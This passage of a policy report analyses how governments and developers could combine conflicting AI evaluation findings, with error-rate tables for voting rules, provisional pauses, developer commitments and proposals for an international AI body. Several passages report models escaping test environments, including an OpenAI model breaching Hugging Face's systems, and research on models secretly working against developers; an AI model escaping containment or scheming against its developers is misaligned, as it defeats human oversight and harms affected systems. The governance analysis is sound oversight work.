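Shared errors thus raise the miss rate under the strictest-finding rule from 0.8% to 10.4%, the same as a majority vote with independent evaluators. They raise the miss rate under a majority vote to 15.2%. Because shared errors halve the difference between the two rules for both misses and false alarms, a miss must still be about ten times as bad as a false alarm for the strictest-finding rule to be the better choice. But most of the benefit of having three evaluators is lost, and recovering it requires giving each evaluator some tasks of its own.

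A government could also misreport its institute's finding. The home government might deny a crossing to protect a successful company, while a rival government might claim one to delay a competitor. In the table, the other two evaluators are honest, and each pair of figures gives the miss rate followed by the false alarm rate.

| Rule | All three honest | One always denies a crossing | One always claims a crossing |
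|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest finding | 0.8% / 27.1% | 4% / 19% | 0% / 100% |
| Majority | 10.4% / 2.8% | 36% / 1% | 4% / 19% |
| Unanimity | 48.8% / 0.1% | 100% / 0% | 36% / 1% |

The strictest-finding rule works well when a government protects its own company, but a hostile government can use it to stop every model. Under a unanimity rule, a hostile government cannot do this alone, but a government can shield its own company by denying that a model is dangerous. A majority vote still works in both cases, though one dishonest denial more than triples its miss rate. Sah and Stiglitz assume that committee members want the same thing and differ only in judgement, so their formula doesn't show how to deal with a government that lies. Evaluators could guard against false claims of danger by accepting a positive finding only if it comes with logs that others can check. A false denial is harder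 to expose, because a deliberately weak test looks much like an accidentally weak one.

Governments might also exclude from the vote any country that would not obey the result. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five countries voting on a climate project, even though one of them will carry it out regardless of the result. They argue that it may be unfair to let that country influence the others when it makes no sacrifice. By the same reasoning, a government that refuses to pause its own developers has a weak claim to a vote on pausing another country's.

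Unequal access makes some votes worth less than others. Suppose that one of the three evaluators gets only the customer version of the model, which refuses most of the test tasks, and therefore misses 70% of real crossings. A majority misses a crossing if both well-equipped evaluators miss it, or if one of them does and the third evaluator does too:

(0.2 × 0.2) + (2 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.264

The three evaluators together would miss 26.4% of crossings, compared with 20% for a single well-equipped one. An evaluator that could not do a proper test should therefore abstain. But the developer or its government could then remove an unwelcome vote by limiting access, so the rule also has to cover blocked tests.

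### Pooling the evidence

A vote reduces each test to yes or no, so it ignores how often the model succeeded. In the hacking task, a model crosses the threshold if it succeeds in at least 3 of 10 attempts. If three institutes record 2, 2 and 8 successes, the model has not crossed the threshold by majority vote, even though it succeeded in 12 of 30 attempts, or 40%, which is above the 30% threshold. If the institutes instead record 3, 1 and 1, the strictest-finding rule requires a pause, although the model succeeded in only 17% of all attempts.

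A panel can also ask why one institute got 8 successes. If the reason was that its testers gave the model better tools, the other two results would be weak evidence of what an attacker could do, and the panel should give them less weight. The panel would need the logs as well as the scores, because an average wouldn't show this difference.

Bostrom and colleagues also start with shared data and reasoning, but warn that sharing can be slow, that the information may be dangerous, and that well-informed people may still disagree. Developers may also want to keep some of the evidence secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential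 information that could help other developers advance faster. A foreign panel with only the public version could not check METR's conclusions.

Even full access might not have settled the matter. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A panel therefore needs a way to decide, such as a vote, when its members interpret the same logs differently.

### Pausing while a panel decides

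A provisional pause gives the panel time to work without exposing the public to the model. In 1974, a large group of American biologists similarly agreed to stop experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they had discussed the dangers. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

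For AI, one positive finding could start a 30-day pause. Suppose the panel misses 5% of the real crossings that reach it and wrongly confirms 2% of the false alarms. A confirmed pause lasts 180 days in total, as does any pause under the other two rules. The table uses the same 1,000 models as before.

| Rule | Dangerous models missed, of 200 | Total days of needless pause |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest finding | 1.6 | 39,024 |
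| Majority | 20.8 | 4,032 |
| Provisional pause and panel | 11.5 | 7,154 |

On these assumptions, the provisional pause is the best of the three rules if a miss does as much harm as about 2 to 18 needless six-month pauses. If a miss does less harm than that, a majority vote is better, and if it does more, the strictest-finding rule is better.

The panel must decide quickly. If it took 120 days, the total needless delay would rise to about 26,000 days, and developers would have a strong reason to oppose the rule. The rule also needs a default outcome in case the panel misses its deadline. Otherwise, a government that wanted the model released could delay the panel until the pause expired.

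### Pausing a release and pausing training

The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) notes that a developer may promise to delay deployment, development or both until safeguards are in place. Conflicting findings affect these two kinds of delay differently.

Countries can use different rules because a developer can pause a release in one country and go ahead in another. Suppose country B has old hospital computers and considers a miss 30 times as bad as a false alarm, while country A considers it 5 times as bad. With the error rates above, B should follow the strictest finding and A should follow the majority. The developer can obey both by selling the model only in A. An attacker in A could still use the model against B, but B avoids adding users of its own and can prepare its hospitals.

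That solution fails for models with public weights and does nothing about a model that the company uses internally.

A training run either continues or stops for everyone. If B wants it stopped, the developer could offer not to sell the new model there. But that would not address the danger if B's objection is that someone could steal the model or that it could escape the developer's control during training.

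A false alarm also does more harm when it stops training, because it delays every customer and leaves expensive computers idle. It may reduce safety if less careful developers catch up. Anthropic, whose original policy included a commitment to pause, argues in its current one that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

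The company now firmly promises to delay highly capable models in only two situations. If it has a significant lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too.

Anthropic's argument is somewhat persuasive for a single company, but every developer could use it to avoid pausing. The argument also supports applying the same rule to all of them. If several developers named the same evaluators and accepted the same rule, each could pause with less fear that the others would overtake it.

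Developers can make a provisional training pause less disruptive by saving a copy of the model and resuming from it later. During the pause, evaluators could test the saved copy while engineers work on safeguards. OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning shows that a developer can briefly interrupt part of its training. Since a short pause is much less disruptive than a long one, it makes sense to start one on a single well-documented finding and require more agreement to extend it.

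### What a developer could promise

A developer could write a rule into its published policy without waiting for governments to agree on one. The terms might look like this.

| Term | Possible commitment |
|---|---|
| Named evaluators | Three institutes, named in advance, receive the same version of the model with refusals removed |
| Deadline | Each institute reports within 30 days |
| Trigger | One positive finding, supported by logs, starts a 30-day pause in release and further training |
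| Decision | A panel reviews all the logs and decides by majority whether the pause continues |
| No decision | The pause continues for another 30 days while a substitute panel decides |
| Blocked access | The developer does not release the model in the country whose institute could not test it |
| Appeal | The developer can present new evidence once, to people who did not make the first decision |

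The developer should name the evaluators before training begins, so it cannot pick them after seeing its own results. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise in frontier models and financial independence from the company among its criteria for evaluators. When countries disagree, the evaluators should also answer to different governments.

The policy should treat a late report differently from a blocked test. If an institute has full access and misses the deadline, the developer can count the missing report as an abstention. Otherwise an institute could stop a model by doing nothing. If the developer or its home government prevents the test, the institute is not at fault, and the developer should not benefit. Under the term in the table, if the White House asked a developer to keep a model from UK AISI, the developer would lose its British sales until UK AISI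 had tested the model. The developer would then have a reason to press the White House to allow the test.

The blocked-access rule is harder to justify for training. If every blocked test stopped training, a home government could halt a company it disliked by blocking a test. It would be fairer to let the remaining evaluators decide by default, along with a substitute chosen by the institute that lost access. The substitute could work in the home country and report only its conclusion.

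A developer's written promise could not override a legal ban on foreign access, and the developer could rewrite the policy when a finding became inconvenient. It could make such a rewrite less likely by promising that no change would apply to a model already under test. Contracts with the evaluators could make the promise more binding, but it is uncertain whether a court would order a company to stop training.

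### Do current frameworks include such a rule?

Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a rule for conflicting findings. Under the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the company's case depends heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose. Anthropic itself determined in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research.

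Anthropic's policy requires the company to commission an external review when a risk report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic asks the reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days, including on any claims they dispute. But the policy doesn't name the reviewers or give them a veto, and it sets no default outcome if they are denied access and no procedure for appeals. Anthropic can also decide before the review is complete.

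Both companies have since given private evaluators more access. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly question them. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has less access and needs approval to publish its review of the chemical and biological part of Anthropic's August risk report.

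OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. A six-person Apollo team is working inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI can request redactions to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that their access fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September.

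These agreements let outsiders learn and publish more, but give them no power to start or extend a pause. The companies also choose the evaluators. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that some of their contracts can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without consent. That could prevent an evaluator from sending its logs to a foreign panel, so pooling would require the developer's permission in advance.

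Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that companies may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment. It says third parties would probably be best placed to judge developers' safety arguments, and that countries with their own regulations should try to harmonise them, including their standards of evidence. Anthropic also says it will try to have external reviews finished before its board and trust consider a risk report, and that it may require this later. It could go further by naming reviewers from several countries and promising to delay a release while any of them has a documented, unresolved objection.

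## Could one international body rule for every country?

An international body could judge a model for every country, but it would need access to the model and governments willing to act on its ruling. The United States and China are best placed to provide both, and neither has offered to. In September 2026, they and the rest of the G20 group of large economies endorsed principles that discourage new AI regulators. Proposals for shared standards and a record of incidents therefore have a better chance of being adopted than those for an international evaluator.

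### Three designs

People who call for an international AI body have different jobs in mind for it.

| Design | What the body decides | What governments still decide |
|---|---|---|
| It tests models | Whether a model has crossed a danger threshold | Whether to enforce the result |
| It certifies regulators | Whether a country's rules and regulator meet a minimum standard | Whether a particular model has crossed a threshold |
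| It sets standards and records incidents | How developers should contain their models and what they should report | Everything about thresholds |

The usual model for a testing body is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Ed Davey, who leads Britain's Liberal Democrats, planned to call for a similar AI agency in September 2026, according to Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested a "technology stability board" to regulate the testing and release of models, according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants the US government to help launch a standards body that would evaluate new language models before their broad release, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Other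 countries could use its results, but they would rely on an evaluator that the developers' home government had helped set up.

The IAEA is an awkward model for AI. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, its inspections verify only what countries without nuclear weapons declare, but an AI inspectorate would have to start with the countries furthest ahead in AI. The IAEA also refers violations to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

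In an open letter on 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for a body with a narrower job. It would set standards for containment (keeping a model from reaching systems outside its test environment) and keep a registry, eventually public, of serious security incidents. The scientists also want developers, as a first step, to cut frontier models off from outside networks under independent oversight, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

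This body would not decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, but its records could help the evaluators who do, because a model's escape from a test is evidence of its hacking ability. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* reports that the letter blames some of the year's incidents on "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". Yann LeCun, a prominent researcher who did not sign, also attributes them mainly to engineering failures. He and the signatories may therefore disagree more about what the incidents imply for future models than about what caused them. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, had said a few days earlier that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

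### How certification would work

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of models or companies. It would cover civilian AI but not systems that governments build for military or intelligence use. The certification process has five steps.

1. Countries with advanced AI industries set up their own regulators, with licences for developers and liability for harm.
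2. A group of countries founds the organisation and agrees on minimum standards.
3. The organisation examines each country to see whether it has put the standards into law and can reliably enforce them.
4. It certifies the countries that pass.
5. Certified countries ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified ones. They may also refuse to export advanced chips to them.

Trager and colleagues sketch what the standards might require. A developer would need a licence to train a model using more than, for example, 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's figure. Before training, it would give its national regulator details of the data, training methods and hardware it planned to use. The developer or a third party would then assess the risks. Operators of data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips could not rent them to unlicensed developers.

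The national regulator would therefore rule on each model, and the organisation would usually not see it. A small country could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, but it would still have to impose any penalties itself.

The plan is modeled on aviation regulation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits countries' oversight of air safety and publishes the results. ICAO can't ground airlines, but the FAA, the American aviation regulator, can bar a country's airlines from the United States if that country's oversight falls short of ICAO's standards. China and the EU have related policies. An airline that wants to fly to the largest markets therefore needs a competent regulator at home. Trager and colleagues also cite research showing that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their aims.

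Governments often hesitate to punish a country that breaks an agreement, because each would prefer that others bear the cost. The founders could therefore make imposing the trade bans a condition of certification, so that a country that failed to impose them could lose its own certificate. The drawback is that if one or two large markets left the agreement, others might follow quickly.

### A model from an uncertified country

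Suppose country D has no certificate and country E has one. If a company in D trains a model, E bars the model from sale regardless of how safe it is. E also bars products that the model helped to develop. A phone maker in any country could not sell a phone in E if it had used the model to design it, and a start-up in E could not sell an app built on the model's published weights. The developer could not easily avoid the ban by training in E, because E's large data centres would serve only licensed companies.

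This would be hard to enforce because a customs officer cannot tell by inspecting a phone whether a model from D helped design it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and say that export control frameworks would have to keep evolving.

Certification also doesn't settle conflicts between two certified countries. If country A's regulator clears a model and country B's finds it dangerous, both may be applying the minimum standards competently. In aviation, countries can add their own requirements. Britain stopped flights to and from Sharm el-Sheikh in Egypt in 2015, after a charter flight from there crashed in the Sinai desert. B could presumably block the model in the same way, while people in A kept using it. If A's regulator kept missing dangerous models, the organisation could withdraw A's certificate, but by then some of those models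 would be on sale.

### What governments have agreed to

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron held a video meeting of about 50 leaders, company executives and researchers, which produced the Paris Declaration. Canada first listed six governments and ten companies as signatories, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). The Dutch government's list, published the next day, names nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It omits one of the ten companies, the Japanese developer Sakana AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the meeting, Arab48 reported, but neither the United States nor China signed. The EU had no official representative at the meeting.

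The signatories endorse "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation", overseen by national authorities, which set or recognise the safety standards. The developers themselves promise only to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices and arrangements. OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed, could argue that their current arrangements already satisfy this promise.

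The declaration includes the beginnings of a standards and records body. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. They will also explore whether a new way to share information about serious incidents would help. The French presidency's announcement set no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), and Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could monitor models in different ways.

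More than 20 countries, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, have backed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, a bolder text led by Finland in favor of mandatory testing before release. Again, the United States and China have not, and Britain had not signed by late September. Darren Jones, a former British minister who wanted Britain to sign, suggested that it stayed aligned with Washington partly because of UK AISI's special access to American models. If he is right, a country with a good evaluator can be reluctant to support a global rule because the evaluator depends on another government that opposes one.

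Britain has its own plan for its 2027 G20 presidency. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September that he wanted "a single set of global principles and standards", according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*. His precedent was the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small G20 working groups agreed on principles for each country to implement, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). On 30 November he named the proposed agreement the Manchester Compact.

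10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four "guardrails" for the compact:

- Humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The guardrail on independent experts would support evaluators' access, but it does not make their findings binding or specify which country's experts qualify. UK AISI was due to publish proposed standards before the G20 leaders met in Florida in December 2026. Burnham hopes for agreement at the Manchester summit on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

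President Trump has said he would resist attempts to rein in what he calls "super intelligence", according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. All G20 members, including China and Russia, endorsed the American-drafted Carolina Principles in September, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. The principles, which leaders were due to adopt formally in December, are not binding, but they ask countries to regulate AI sector by sector and avoid creating new regulatory bodies for it. Canada, France, Japan and Britain backed both the principles and the Paris Declaration. The two are compatible because the declaration creates no regulator, but Solomon's stability board would be hard to reconcile with the principles.

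Later in September, after Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". An incident channel can help after something goes wrong, but it doesn't let either country test the other's models beforehand. Trust is also low. Earlier that month, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster accused the United States of using safety boundaries to assert control over AI.

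Burnham needs both the American and Chinese governments for the compact. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report from 4 December, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a tight schedule as obstacles.

### Secrecy, capture, delay and second opinions

A body that tested the most advanced models would learn how companies build them, and perhaps how to misuse them. Its staff could leak this information, or a hacker could steal it. Trager and colleagues consider such leaks likely if an international body scrutinised the leading companies, so they leave that work to national regulators.

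That reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because even changing a standard can reveal a secret. If a company found a way to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing power, a regulator might want to lower the licensing threshold from 10^24 operations to 10^23. Competitors would learn from the change that someone had made a large advance.

The IAEA faced a similar difficulty after the 1991 Gulf War, when it began using national intelligence about secret nuclear sites. It had staff sign nondisclosure agreements, let only a few people see the intelligence and allowed governments to brief its director general privately. A government could also recommend an AI standard to an international body without explaining the technical reason, but other members might then be less willing to adopt it. Trager and colleagues expect that leading countries would still withhold some information.

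Capture is a risk because the countries with the most to lose from a strict ruling would also have the most influence over the body. The IAEA reserves board seats for the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology. A similar rule for AI would favour the United States and China. Without one, they might not join. Trager and colleagues therefore want a board that also includes technical experts, civil society and countries without frontier developers. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, goes further and divides votes equally among environmental, social and economic members. That would be harder to copy for AI, because a government can refuse to let outsiders test its companies' models.

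An international body might also be too slow. If Britain keeps to its schedule, an agreement on principles will come 14 months after Burnham's UN speech, without any new institution. Trager and colleagues proposed a body whose structure they thought countries could agree on within six months of a summit. Once it existed, national regulators would handle individual models, so a launch would not have to wait for an international committee. The scientists also avoid part of the delay by asking developers to adopt strict containment immediately, while governments negotiate.

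A single evaluator for the whole world would end the independent second tests that can catch a threshold crossing the first evaluator missed. Certifying national evaluators carries a similar risk, because a respected regulator can still fail on a particular product. ICAO's audits did not stop the FAA from approving the Boeing 737 MAX.

An international body could work alongside national ones. The FAA, for example, runs its own assessments of foreign regulators alongside ICAO's audits. But the founders would have to explicitly protect countries' freedom to do their own assessments. The certification system of the International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical goods, forbids countries from repeating each other's tests, partly so that they can't use testing for political ends. Trager and colleagues also warn that separate national checks could make the international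 certificate less valuable.

### What could the body do without the United States?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies, so an international body without US consent could not count on seeing their unreleased models. It could not stop a training run in Texas either. Refusing to export chips to the US would have little effect, because most of the advanced ones come from American companies.

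The import ban would be almost impossible to use against the United States. American companies use American models to write software and design products, so a ban on goods made with uncertified AI would come close to an embargo on American exports. If members barred only the models themselves, they would lose some of the best AI systems, including those that help find flaws in their own software, while attackers elsewhere could still use those systems.

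*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (Trager, Kreps and Harack) suggests beginning with a few major players whose trade policies would encourage others to join. A founding group without the United States would have less to offer newcomers, but it could still make its members' rules consistent. If the EU took part, the AI Office could use the shared standards when questioning American companies that sell models in Europe.

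Members could do other work without the US government's permission. They could pool their tests of models with public weights, including Chinese ones. They could also maintain the incident registry that the scientists want, because victims can report an attack even if the developer doesn't. One such victim, Hugging Face, whose systems an OpenAI model breached, has signed the Paris Declaration.

American developers could submit their models voluntarily, as they do with UK AISI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have already signed the declaration, although their government has not. But the White House could ask them to withhold a model from an international evaluator, as it reportedly did with UK AISI.
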